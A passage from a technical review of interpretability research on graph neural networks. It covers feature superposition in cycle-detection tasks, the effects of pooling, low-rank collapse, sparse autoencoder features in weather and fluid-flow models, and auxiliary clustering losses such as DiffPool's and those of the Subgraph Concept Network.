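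At large widths, the class centroids among the graph embeddings came close to the best possible arrangement, but the node-level features often remained about as entangled as random directions, or more entangled. For each node type, these features were whether a node had that type and whether it had a neighbor of that type.

Pertl and colleagues conclude that the later layers largely resolve the superposition that remains in the node embeddings. This is plausible, but the graph-level and node-level measurements also differ. The graph-level directions are the centroids of the classes the network was trained to predict, minus their common average. The node-level directions are uncentred probe normals for properties that are not in the loss. The node level may also have as many as 32 features, compared with 16 classes, so its superposition index could stay above 1 at widths that are large enough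 for the classes. WNO accounts for the number of features, so its high node-level values are stronger evidence of entanglement.

### Four cycle lengths

In CONJUNCTION, the features are cycles of three, four, five and six nodes. Label A applies if a graph contains both a triangle and a hexagon, and label B if it contains both a square and a pentagon. The graphs are split equally among those with only label A, only label B, both labels and neither. The graphs with neither label contain one of the four remaining pairs, such as a triangle and a square, so the network cannot rely on a single motif.

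Each motif that occurs in a graph appears one to nine times. The copies share no nodes, and short paths connect them. The only input feature is a node's degree (its number of neighbours), so the network has to detect the cycles through message passing.

Pertl and colleagues trained three-layer networks with 16 dimensions per layer, using 250 seeds for each architecture. They then fitted node-level probes to detect whether a node lay on a cycle of each length, and graph-level probes to detect whether the graph contained one. Each of the four features could have had its own axis, but many highly accurate networks, including some with perfect test accuracy, had a superposition index above 1 and a WNO well above 0.

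The table gives the share of runs in which the directions of at least one pair of motifs had an absolute cosine above 0.9, meaning they were within 26° of pointing the same way or opposite ways. About one in a million pairs of random directions in 16 dimensions would be this closely aligned.

| Network | Pooling | Node level: at least one pair | Node level: all pairs | Graph level: at least one pair |
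|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Maximum | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Maximum | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Maximum | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

The pairs of motifs that most often shared a direction were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. In 15.1% of GCN runs with mean pooling, all four motifs had nearly the same direction, which Pertl and colleagues describe as a general measure of "cycleness". No run had all four aligned at graph level.

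They argue that maximum pooling reduces sharing because one coordinate cannot signal two motifs at once. If a triangle already produces a large value there, the maximum hides whatever a hexagon adds. At node level, the share of runs with an aligned pair fell with maximum pooling in all three architectures, but with about 250 runs per setting, only the GCN's drop of 9 percentage points is clearly larger than chance. At graph level, maximum pooling more than halved the share for GCN but raised it for GIN and GAT. GIN's rise, from 1.1% to 9.2%, is also unlikely to be due to chance. Maximum pooling therefore does not reliably reduce sharing among graph embeddings.

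The lenient threshold for probes makes the node-level figures harder to interpret. The dataset is built so that roughly 30% of nodes lie on no cycle. A direction that only separated cycle nodes from the rest would have an AUC of about 0.7 for each of the four lengths, so it would be counted as four learned features, with a cosine of 1 between each pair. Some of the high cosines may therefore come from probes that found little information about a particular length, rather than from four well-formed features sharing a direction. The percentages also cover all runs, including inaccurate ones.

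### Why similar cycles align

Pertl and colleagues explain the alignment of similar lengths through walks on the graph. If we ignore the non-linear steps, the node embeddings after $L$ rounds of message passing are approximately

$$H^{(L)}\approx\sum_{k=0}^{L}\tilde A^k X\,\Theta_k$$

Here $X$ contains the input features, the normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde A$ records which nodes are joined, and the $\Theta_k$ are matrices of learned weights. Entry $(i, j)$ of $\tilde A^k$ adds up the walks of $k$ steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, so the diagonal entries describe closed walks, which return to their starting node. A closed walk around a triangle takes three steps, and one around a square takes four. On this account, detectors for different cycle lengths have to reuse many of the same short closed walks, so their directions overlap, especially when the lengths are close.

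This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks had only three layers. The sum therefore stops at $k=3$ and includes no closed walks around a square, pentagon or hexagon. The formula also adds closed walks to all the other walks of the same length, weighted by the features of the nodes they reach.

Alternatively, the networks could have recognised the longer cycles by how far their nodes are from the anchor, the one node that connects each cycle in the dataset to the rest of the graph. The anchor has at least three neighbours, while the cycle's other nodes have exactly two. In a triangle, both of the other nodes are next to the anchor, while in a hexagon one is three edges away. Cycles of similar length would still look alike from most of their nodes, so their directions should align under this explanation too. But the explanation depends on how cycles are attached in the dataset,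 and the same alignment might not appear among rings in molecules, which often share atoms and have several attachments.

After pooling, the directions were related more closely to the labels. In GIN with mean pooling, the directions for triangles and hexagons aligned, while those for squares and pentagons were opposite. Pertl and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject graphs that contain only one motif of a required pair. Part of the alignment between triangles and hexagons may come from the data, because 80% of graphs with a triangle also contain a hexagon, compared with a third of graphs without a triangle. A graph-level probe for triangles can therefore improve by responding to hexagons. But squares and pentagons occur together just as often, so co-occurrence cannot explain why their directions were opposite.

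### Pooling between the mean and the maximum

To study pooling more gradually, Pertl and colleagues used a power mean. For non-negative values $x_1,\dots,x_N$ in one coordinate, it is

$$y=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. If one node out of 100 has the value 1 and the others have 0, the result is 0.01 for $p=1$, 0.32 for $p=4$ and 0.56 for $p=8$. Increasing $p$ therefore also reduces the dilution caused by averaging.

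The paper measures how closely each feature direction follows a single coordinate axis by dividing the direction's largest absolute entry by its Euclidean length. A direction along one axis scores 1. The lowest possible score in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt d$, which the paper incorrectly gives as the score for a random direction. In 16 dimensions, the minimum is 0.25 and a random direction scores about 0.5.

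On PAIRWISE, raising $p$ above 1 generally increased alignment with the axes. When the final pooling step was changed, the effect was clearest in the graph embeddings. Using a power mean to combine neighbours in the last message-passing layer instead increased alignment in both latent spaces and lowered the superposition index of the node-level features. Sharper final pooling also lowered the node-level index, but only in networks with more dimensions than classes. In narrow networks, values of $p$ above 2 sometimes made training less stable and reduced alignment.

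The way training distributes its updates partly explains this. Mean pooling gives every node the same gradient in a given coordinate, whereas a power mean gives each node a gradient proportional to $x_i^{\,p-1}$. With $p=4$, a node with twice the value of another receives eight times the gradient, so coordinates that are already large for a feature grow fastest. Pertl and colleagues also simulated maximum pooling with random noise and found that vectors along an axis lost less information than vectors at arbitrary angles, which have many small entries that noise could easily replace.

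Alignment with the axes should help methods that use one coordinate at a time, such as the Concept Distillation Module, which defines its clusters by on-off patterns. It does not by itself help k-means, because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

### Low-rank collapse

Sometimes the graph embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than the network has learned features. Let $H$ be a matrix with one graph embedding per row. Pertl and colleagues count its singular values that are at least a small fraction $\tau$ of the largest one:

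$$r_\tau(H)=\#\{i:\ \sigma_i(H)/\sigma_1(H)\ge\tau\},\qquad \tau=10^{-4}$$

They call a network collapsed if this number is lower than the number of learned features. In that case the features cannot all have independent directions, however wide the layer is. All the graph embeddings lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but graphs in the same class may still have different embeddings. In neural collapse, by contrast, the embeddings of each class move towards a single point.

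On PAIRWISE, some networks of width 16 eventually used all 16 dimensions. Others used fewer throughout training, sometimes far fewer than the number of features they had learned. Their smallest singular values increased briefly, but the networks then returned to the low-rank state. Accuracy could still be high, because a linear head can separate many classes within a small subspace. Rank is a more reliable basis for conclusions than the angles between features, because an invertible linear change of the latent space can alter those angles but not the exact rank.

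Pertl and colleagues propose two causes. One is the ReLU function. If a coordinate is negative for every graph just before the last ReLU, it becomes zero everywhere and the network loses a dimension.

The other is the loss. Early in training, each class direction tends to line up with the head's weights for that class, and the loss is lower when directions for different classes point away from each other. Suppose three classes point 120° apart in a plane, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If one direction tilts into a third dimension until its component there is 60% of its length, its cosine with the other two becomes −0.4. This raises the loss, so gradient descent pushes the direction back into the plane. The network starts using the third dimension only if doing so improves its predictions enough to outweigh this penalty.

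This argument also suggests that collapse should be less stable when the subspace has too few dimensions for the number of classes. In $r$ dimensions, at most $r+1$ directions can all form obtuse angles with each other, and at most $2r$ can avoid acute angles, so a very small subspace cannot keep 16 classes apart in this way. The argument is a sketch of the training dynamics, not a proof that networks will stay collapsed. In the experiments, collapse was more common in networks with narrower last layers, in tasks with more features, and in GIN than in GCN.

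Pertl and colleagues recommend three changes: a modest increase in width, LeakyReLU in place of ReLU in the last layers, and sharper pooling as long as training remains stable. The evidence for these differs:

- Width reduced overlap overall, but a modest increase could make it worse if it moved the network towards the peak near 16.
- LeakyReLU passes on a small fraction of each negative value, so a coordinate that is always negative no longer disappears. The test covered 15 training runs of a GIN with 12 input types and a last layer of width 6, and measured rank rather than readability.
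- Sharper pooling made the axes easier to match with features on PAIRWISE, but maximum pooling had mixed effects on the graph embeddings for CONJUNCTION.

Both datasets are also much simpler than most real tasks. The researchers knew all the relevant features in advance and chose which ones to probe for. In Mutagenicity, the true features are unknown, may occur together and may vary in strength. Probing for suggested groups such as NO2 would measure overlap only among those groups. The experiments show that shared directions can coexist with high accuracy and ample width, but not how often shared directions make clusters unreadable in real data.

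### One cluster for several features

Even if every feature had its own axis, k-means would have trouble with graphs that contain several features. It assigns each graph to exactly one cluster, so it cannot put a graph with a triangle and a hexagon in both a triangle cluster and a hexagon cluster.

Each graph in CONJUNCTION contains either two of the four kinds of cycle or all four, which gives seven possible combinations. K-means with four clusters cannot produce one cluster per kind of cycle, because each graph would have to belong to several. With seven clusters it might recover each combination, but the graphs with triangles would then be spread over four clusters, and someone looking at the drawings would have to work out what those clusters have in common. The sixteen independent features in PAIRWISE allow 65,536 combinations.

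A representation that allows several features at once avoids this. Write an embedding as

$$z\approx W\alpha+b$$

where the columns of $W$ are feature directions and $\alpha$ says how strongly each one is present. K-means is the special case in which $b$ is zero and $\alpha$ has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1, so that each embedding is approximated by its cluster centre. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from the data and allows a limited number of entries to be non-zero, each with its own strength. It usually has more features than the embedding has coordinates, so it can represent features in superposition. Its directions still need testing, because an accurate reconstruction of the embeddings does not imply that the network uses those directions.

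### Sparse autoencoders on graph networks

The most thorough tests so far were run on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. This graph neural network represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 nodes and predicts the weather six hours ahead. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on its node embeddings from the eighth of 16 message-passing layers. Each embedding has 512 coordinates, and the autoencoder represents it with at most 32 of 4,096 features.

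One feature was active mainly near tropical cyclones. Used to detect cyclones, it had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single coordinate of the original embeddings scored 0.01. This shows the information was spread over several coordinates, although a linear probe using all 512 might have found it too. Features from an untrained GraphCast also followed daily and seasonal cycles, but the most active ones mainly corresponded to fixed regions of the globe.

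MacMillan and Ouellette then tested whether the cyclone feature affected the model's forecasts. They multiplied its strength by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida and left the rest of the embedding unchanged. Larger factors produced stronger storms and smaller factors weaker ones. The storm kept roughly the same path and weakened over land, except at the largest factor, which caused unphysical growth. For moderate changes, wind and pressure also stayed in approximate physical balance. They did not run this test on the features that followed sea ice, and noted that the evidence for them was only correlational.

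*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) extended the analysis of cyclone features to all 16 layers and treated the features as candidate readouts of a storm's properties. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added the controls needed for a causal claim. In seven storms, they lowered a feature associated with convection to its normal level for calm weather, which reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same to a feature associated with low-level rotation reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. Changing other features that were active about as often reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa, so the effect depended on which feature they changed.

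Strengthening the features also improved forecasts of these storms, which GraphCast tends to make too weak. With the best factor for each storm chosen in hindsight, the median error in central pressure fell by 51% for the convection feature and 42% for the rotation feature. When Gu and Last instead chose each storm's factor from the other six storms, the convection feature raised the median error from 6.4 hPa in the unmodified forecast to 7.4 hPa. The rotation feature reduced it to 2.5 hPa, slightly worse than the 2.3 hPa from a standard statistical correction. The features therefore affect the forecast, but this does not make them reliable controls.

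Some GraphCast features are active at fixed nodes of the mesh, whatever the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette had called these spurious and left open whether they mattered to the model. When Gu and Last removed one, the global error in a standard pressure-related measure rose by 19% after 48 hours. Removing a different feature with similar coverage had almost no effect, and many of the other mesh features also mattered less. So a feature that means nothing to a meteorologist can still be important to the model's computation.

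Networks that simulate fluid flow provide a different kind of causal evidence. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied MeshGraphNet, a graph network that predicts flow on a mesh. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) tried to shift the timing of its predicted vortices by editing the node embeddings. They found pairs of features that oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, then rotated each pair smoothly over time. This reduced the error by 26.1% with features from a sparse autoencoder, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with the original coordinates. Scaling, shifting or fixing individual features had no effect or made the predictions much worse.

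The comparison suggests that sparse features are a useful basis for editing the network. It is weaker evidence about what any one feature means, because Hu and colleagues optimised the rotations to reach the desired output. The target was also the network's own prediction shifted in time, not a measured flow.

Neither GraphCast nor MeshGraphNet pools its nodes into a graph embedding. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied pooled embeddings from SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step. Their autoencoder represented 32,054 graph embeddings with 1,024 features, of which 64 were active on average. In one training run, separate features responded almost exclusively to molecules containing fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine.

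Two further checks limit what these features show about the trained network. Linear probes on an untrained network with the same architecture predicted chemical properties almost as well as probes on the trained one. For drug-likeness, they explained 0.581 of the variance on the untrained network and 0.586 on the trained one. A S and colleagues did not train an autoencoder on the untrained network, so the halogen features might appear there too. The features also changed between training runs of the autoencoder. The average cosine between a feature and its closest match in another run was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random directions, and only 2.7% of features had a match above 0.5.

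They tested each feature by setting it to zero, reconstructing the graph embedding and applying the probes again. For the largest effects, predictions of the property associated with the feature worsened about 8 to 23 times as much as predictions of the other properties did on average. Because the trained weights no longer existed, they could not test whether SynFlowNet would build different molecules, so the results show only that the probes depend on the feature.

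None of these networks classifies whole graphs, so the causal results do not yet show how a graph classifier uses its features. Tools for finding out exist. For example, *MINAR* (2026) adapts edge attribution patching to graph networks. Edge attribution patching uses a first-order approximation to estimate how much removing each computational connection would change the loss, which takes less computing than removing the connections one at a time.

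For a classifier with mean pooling followed directly by a linear head, the simplest test takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a sparse autoencoder on the last layer's node embeddings finds a feature with direction $d_j$, and its average strength over the nodes of a graph is $\bar\alpha_j$. Removing it from every node, while leaving everything else unchanged, changes a class score with weights $w$ by

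$$\Delta s=-\bar\alpha_j\,w^{\top}d_j$$

With two classes, $w$ should be the difference between their weights. If $w^{\top}d_j$ is zero, the feature doesn't affect the head's classification, even if a probe can detect it perfectly and its drawings all show the same motif. If removing $d_j$ causes a large change, the researcher should compare it with the effect of removing other features of similar strength and frequency, as Gu and Last did. Superposition complicates the result because removing $d_j$ also removes part of any other feature that points in a similar direction.

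## Losses that train clusters inside the network

K-means groups the embeddings of a trained network, so it does not affect what the network learns. Clustering can also be built into the network, so that training shapes the clusters and the classifier together. The most elaborate example is the Subgraph Concept Network (2026), which adds four auxiliary objectives to the classification loss. Its accuracy is similar to or better than that of the older pooling method DiffPool, and it spreads nodes over all its clusters, whereas DiffPool often puts every node into one. But the concepts it assigns to its clusters predict the class poorly on their own, and no experiment separates the effects of the four objectives.

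### Concept Graph Networks

The Concept Graph Networks that Magister and colleagues introduced in 2022 apply the Concept Distillation Module after the last message-passing layer. This module turns the embedding $h_i$ of node $i$ into a concept vector $q_i$ with a normalised softmax:

$$\tilde q_{iu}=\frac{\exp(h_{iu})}{\sum_{v=1}^{m}\exp(h_{iv})},\qquad q_{iu}=\frac{\tilde q_{iu}}{\max_v \tilde q_{iv}+\epsilon}$$

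Here $m$ is the number of coordinates, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the largest value in the vector scales the largest coordinate to about 1. The on-off codes that define the concepts use a threshold of 0.5. Without $\epsilon$, the formula simplifies to $q_{iu}=\exp(h_{iu}-\max_v h_{iv})$, so a coordinate is on if $h_{iu}$ is within $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ of the largest $h_{iv}$.

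The paper illustrates this with two nodes:

| Node | Embedding | After softmax | After division | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−1.2, 2.3) | (0.03, 0.97) | (0.03, 1) | (0, 1) |
| b | (2.2, 1.8) | (0.60, 0.40) | (1, 0.67) | (1, 1) |

Magister and colleagues give (1, 0) as the code for node b because their example stops after the softmax. The nodes belong to different concepts either way, but the division makes many more codes possible. Softmax values sum to 1, so without the division at most one can exceed 0.5, and ten coordinates allow only 11 codes. With the division, several coordinates can be on at once, and ten allow 1,023.

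The user therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of concepts, and training determines how many the network uses. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, the network formed so many tiny clusters that the researchers tried shorter concept vectors and settled on 10 coordinates instead of 40. Some clusters contained a single node, such as the top of a house that a random edge had joined to the base graph. Magister and colleagues count such rare concepts as an advantage over k-means, although one node cannot show a recurring pattern.

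The paper describes no loss term that rewards good clusters, so the codes take whatever form helps classification. Completeness was up to about 12 points higher than for GCExplainer on an equivalent network, except on Reddit-Binary, where one poor run lowered the average.

A Logic Explained Network takes these concept vectors, or their average for a whole graph, as input. This small classifier uses attention to concentrate on a few inputs, and a user can extract logical rules from it. One rule for BA-Shapes classifies a node as the middle of a house if it has either of two concepts, one for middle nodes on the near side of the connection to the base graph and one for those on the far side. The rules were at least 90% accurate on the synthetic datasets and averaged fewer than three terms.

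All those synthetic datasets were node-classification tasks, where the rules apply directly to each node's code. Averaging makes such rules harder to apply to whole graphs, because a small motif can rarely raise a coordinate's average to the threshold of 0.5.

Users can also correct a node's code by hand and let the classifier predict again. These corrections raised accuracy above 98% on most of the synthetic datasets. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, fewer than ten corrections raised it by up to about 10 points. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the codes, but weaker evidence of a practical benefit, because the person making the correction has to know which concept is right.

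### DiffPool and its two losses

DiffPool replaces the single average with learned groups. Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, trained two graph networks side by side. One computes node embeddings $Z$, and the other computes each node's membership in a fixed number of clusters:

$$S=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GNN}_{\text{pool}}(A,X)\big),\qquad X'=S^{\top}Z,\qquad A'=S^{\top}AS$$

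The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes, and $X$ holds the node features. As in MinCutPool, the clusters become the nodes of a smaller graph, with features $X'$ and connection strengths $A'$. A final step puts everything into one cluster to produce the graph embedding.

Ying and colleagues found it difficult to train the memberships with the classification loss alone, because the network could get stuck in poor solutions early on. They added two auxiliary objectives:

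$$L_{\text{link}}=\big\|A-SS^{\top}\big\|_F,\qquad L_{\text{ent}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}S_{ik}\log S_{ik}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Entry $(i,j)$ of $SS^{\top}$ is high if nodes $i$ and $j$ have similar memberships, so the link loss encourages joined nodes to share a cluster and other pairs to be in different clusters. The entropy loss encourages each node to belong clearly to one cluster.

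The link loss had little effect on accuracy. Adding it raised accuracy by 0.03 to 0.66 points on four datasets and lowered it by 0.10 points on COLLAB. Ying and colleagues reported that the loss made results vary less between runs and improved the clusters, but their evidence for better clusters came from looking at drawings of a few graphs. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the two losses without class labels and treats the cluster in which a node has its largest membership as that node's community.

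The link loss can conflict with the way DiffPool computes memberships. Two nodes with identical features and surroundings get identical memberships, however far apart they are. Ying and colleagues saw this in molecules, where DiffPool grouped distant atoms. *Automatic Identification of Chemical Moieties* (2022) treats this as a problem because the losses are based on the assumption that distant nodes have different representations. For finding concepts, however, it is useful to have every NO2 group in the same cluster, and the link loss works against this.

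### How all the nodes end up in one cluster

Suppose a graph consists of two triangles joined by one edge, and the network has two clusters. The two losses are as follows.

| Memberships | Link loss | Entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| One triangle in each cluster | 2.83 | 0 |
| Every node half in each cluster | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| All nodes in one cluster | 4.69 | 0 |

The entropy loss is as low when all nodes collapse into a single cluster as when they are assigned correctly, so *Automatic Identification of Chemical Moieties* is mistaken in crediting this loss with preventing the collapse. The loss may even cause it. If every node starts with 51% membership in the first cluster, the quickest way to reduce the entropy is to move them all to 100%.

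The link loss opposes collapse but must outweigh the other terms to prevent it. Extreme memberships are also hard to change, because the derivative of a softmax membership $s$ with respect to its own score is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at $s=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $s=0.99$.

Training on the classification loss may leave the network in the collapsed state, because the sum of all the node vectors can be enough to classify the graph, as it is on STARS.

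### Modularity and a penalty for collapse

In *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2023) found that pooling methods of this kind often missed cluster structure that k-means recovered from learned node embeddings. The 2020 preprint by Tsitsulin and colleagues includes results for three citation networks. The methods were trained without topic labels. The scores are normalised mutual information, which is 100 if the clusters match the papers' topics perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

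| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on learned node embeddings | 52.7 | 40.4 | 22.0 |
| MinCutPool | 35.8 | 25.9 | 25.4 |
| Modularity loss | 48.8 | 33.7 | 29.8 |

MinCutPool is trained to cut as few edges as possible between clusters, with an extra loss term to prevent collapse. On Cora, this term dominated training so strongly that the cut became worse than a random one. On two networks of Amazon products, MinCutPool failed to converge.

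Tsitsulin and colleagues proposed a different loss for $k$ clusters:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2m}\mathrm{Tr}\big(C^{\top}BC\big)+\frac{\sqrt k}{n}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i\Big\|-1,\qquad B=A-\frac{dd^{\top}}{2m}$$

Row $C_i$ holds the memberships of node $i$, $d$ lists each node's number of neighbours, and $m$ is the number of edges. The first term is the negative modularity of the clusters. Modularity compares the number of edges inside clusters with the number expected if the same nodes were joined at random. The remaining terms form the collapse penalty, which depends only on the total membership of each cluster.

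The penalty is 0 for clusters of equal size and $\sqrt k-1$ if all nodes are in one cluster. With the 16 clusters used in the experiments, it can reach 3, although the preprint gives its maximum as 1. The penalty is also 0 if every node is spread evenly over all clusters, so only the modularity term favours clear memberships. For the two triangles, the correct split now has clearly the lowest total loss, at −0.36, compared with 0 for even memberships and 0.41 for a single cluster.

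*Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (2025) adds three more terms, including one that keeps the cluster centres apart and one based on the entropy of the memberships.

Even so, the modularity loss matched the topics less well than k-means on Cora and Citeseer. It is also designed to find communities within one large graph, which are not the same as concepts. A concept should include every copy of a motif, but putting two unconnected house motifs in the same cluster slightly lowers modularity, because the random graph used for comparison would be expected to have a few edges between them.

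### K-means as a pooling layer

HELP, or Hierarchical Explainable Latent Pooling, puts k-means inside the network and needs no auxiliary objective for the clusters. After several message-passing layers, it runs k-means on the node embeddings from all the graphs in a training batch. It then merges connected nodes that fall in the same cluster and gives each merged node the average embedding of the nodes it replaces. Further layers repeat these steps on the smaller graphs.

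HELP merges only connected nodes, so two copies of a chemical group at opposite ends of a molecule can become two nodes with the same concept. This avoids the conflict in DiffPool between grouping similar nodes and grouping nearby ones. It also lets HELP distinguish one large ring from two smaller ones, which ordinary message passing cannot do when all the nodes have the same features. The nodes in each ring have identical embeddings, so each ring merges into a single node, and the network can count the merged nodes.

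Jürß and colleagues had to solve two problems. The first is that a batch may not contain every concept, but k-means still returns the requested number of clusters, so it splits one of the concepts present into two clusters. HELP therefore merges cluster centres that are close together relative to the distance between the two farthest centres. The second is that each node is assigned to exactly one cluster. Gradients pass through the averaged embeddings, but they don't reflect the effect of moving a node to another cluster.

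To estimate that effect, the researchers randomly perturbed the embeddings, fitted a plane to the resulting losses and followed its slope. This took more computation and gave no clear improvement. The simpler version was about as accurate as a standard GCN and DiffPool, and had better concept completeness and conformity than GCExplainer and DiffPool.

### The Subgraph Concept Network

The Subgraph Concept Network combines concept vectors with soft clusters like DiffPool's. Magister and colleagues designed it to provide concepts for nodes, for parts of a graph and for the whole graph, after finding little structure in embeddings pooled with a mean. It processes a graph in five steps:

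1. Message passing and a normalised softmax give each node a concept vector.
2. Another message-passing layer and an ordinary softmax give node $i$ a membership $c_{ik}$ in each of $K$ clusters. The nodes with high membership in a cluster form a "subgraph", though they need not be connected.
3. The network makes one copy of the graph per cluster. It multiplies each node's vector by the node's membership and weakens edges between nodes that do not share a cluster. Each copy then goes through its own message-passing layers and another concept layer.
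4. A weighted average combines the node vectors in each copy, and a further concept layer turns the result into a subgraph concept.
5. A small neural network gives each subgraph concept an importance score between 0 and 1. The $K$ scores form the graph embedding, which passes through one last concept layer to a linear classifier head.

The weighted average in step 4 is

$$h_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_{ik}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ik}+\epsilon}$$

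where $h_{ik}$ is the scaled vector of node $i$ in copy $k$. This should reduce dilution. Suppose nine grid nodes have a membership of 0.97 in one cluster and 91 base nodes have a membership of 0.03. The grid nodes then supply 76% of the total weight in that cluster, compared with 9% in an ordinary mean.

Keeping all the original nodes also allows the whole graph to be drawn with each node coloured by cluster membership, whereas DiffPool's later layers work only with merged nodes.

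The importance scores create a narrow bottleneck because the classifier head receives only two numbers per graph in Grid and STARS, four in Grid-House and House-Colour, and ten in Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. Each cluster therefore needs a stable meaning. If the grid were in cluster 1 in one graph and in cluster 2 in another, nothing in the head's input would show which score described it.

### Four auxiliary objectives

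The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{entropy}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{connectivity}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{utilisation}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{consistency}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for classification. The paper explains the four additional losses in words, so the formulas below are reconstructions, and details such as the scaling may differ from the code.

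**Entropy.** This is DiffPool's entropy loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac{1}{n\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_{ik}\log c_{ik}$$

This loss prevents a node from being divided among several clusters. The calculation leaves out the padding nodes that the software adds to make all graphs in a batch the same size.

**Connectivity.** This loss is meant to prevent clusters made of scattered nodes. Let $s_{ij}=\sum_k c_{ik}c_{jk}$ be the similarity of two nodes' memberships. The loss has three parts:

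$$P_{\text{pos}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)\ \text{joined}}\max(0,\ \delta-s_{ij}),\qquad P_{\text{neg}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)\ \text{not joined}}s_{ij}$$

$$P_{\text{iso}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ \max\Big(0,\ \tau-\sum_{j\in N(i)}s_{ij}\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{connectivity}}=\alpha P_{\text{pos}}+\beta P_{\text{neg}}+\gamma P_{\text{iso}}$$

The positive part penalises joined nodes whose memberships are less similar than a minimum $\delta$. The negative part penalises similar memberships in nodes that are not joined, which also discourages the network from putting every node in one cluster. The isolation part penalises a node that has too little in common with its neighbours, and Magister and colleagues prioritised it over the other two.

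The negative part has the side effect of penalizing a cluster that contains a whole motif, because most pairs of nodes within a motif are not joined by an edge. A 3×3 grid has 36 pairs of nodes but only 12 edges, so putting the whole grid in one cluster incurs a penalty for the other 24 pairs. For a 16-node star, 105 of the 120 pairs are penalized.

**Utilisation.** This loss prevents the network from leaving clusters unused. Let $p_k$ be the average membership of all nodes in cluster $k$:

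$$L_{\text{utilisation}}=1+\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

The result is 0 if the clusters have equal total membership and 1 if one cluster contains everything.

**Consistency.** This loss prevents clusters from changing their meaning between graphs. It compares pairs of nodes across a batch and penalises different memberships in nodes with similar embeddings:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}\ w_{ij}\,\frac{\|c_i-c_j\|}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1+\cos(h_i,h_j)}{2}$$

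It is useful to see how these losses respond to two bad solutions. The values below are for a connected graph and four clusters.

| Loss | All nodes in one cluster | Every node spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 1 |
| Connectivity: positive part | 0 | Above 0 if $\delta>0.25$ |
| Connectivity: negative part | 1 | 0.25 |
| Connectivity: isolation part | 0, unless $\tau$ is very high | Depends on $\tau$ |
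| Utilisation | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0 | 0 |

Only the utilisation loss and the negative part of the connectivity loss discourage collapse into a single cluster. The entropy and consistency losses are both at their minimum when there is only one cluster, so adding them without the utilisation loss could make collapse more likely.

The utilisation loss may also explain a flaw in one of the paper's drawings. In a Grid-House graph with both motifs, the network put the grid and the house into one subgraph and divided the base graph among the other three. Magister and colleagues suggest that there were too few clusters or that the connectivity loss was too weak, but the utilisation loss also favours this result because it is lower when the clusters are used more equally. In a typical graph of 123 nodes, combining the motifs and dividing the base graph equally among three clusters gives a utilisation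 loss of 0.04. The division a person would find most natural, with each motif in its own cluster and the base graph divided between the other two, gives 0.25 because the motifs are so small.

### Accuracy and the use of clusters

Magister and colleagues compared the Subgraph Concept Network with their Concept Graph Networks, which used mean pooling or DiffPool, and with GIP, which matches parts of a graph to learned prototypes. They again trained each network five times.

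| Dataset | Subgraph Concept Network (%) | Mean pooling (%) | DiffPool (%) | GIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.40 | 98.60 | 98.05 | 100.00 |
| Grid-House | 89.50 | 80.40 | 50.00 | 100.00 |
| STARS | 99.13 | 98.87 | 99.20 | 99.27 |
| House-Colour | 99.60 | 99.60 | 98.90 | 100.00 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.53 | 78.77 | 79.67 | 78.42 |
| Reddit-Binary | 91.23 | 90.49 | 89.88 | 88.89 |

The only large differences are on Grid-House. The Subgraph Concept Network beat mean pooling by 9 points there, which is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. DiffPool scored exactly 50% in every run, the score a network would get by always predicting the same class.

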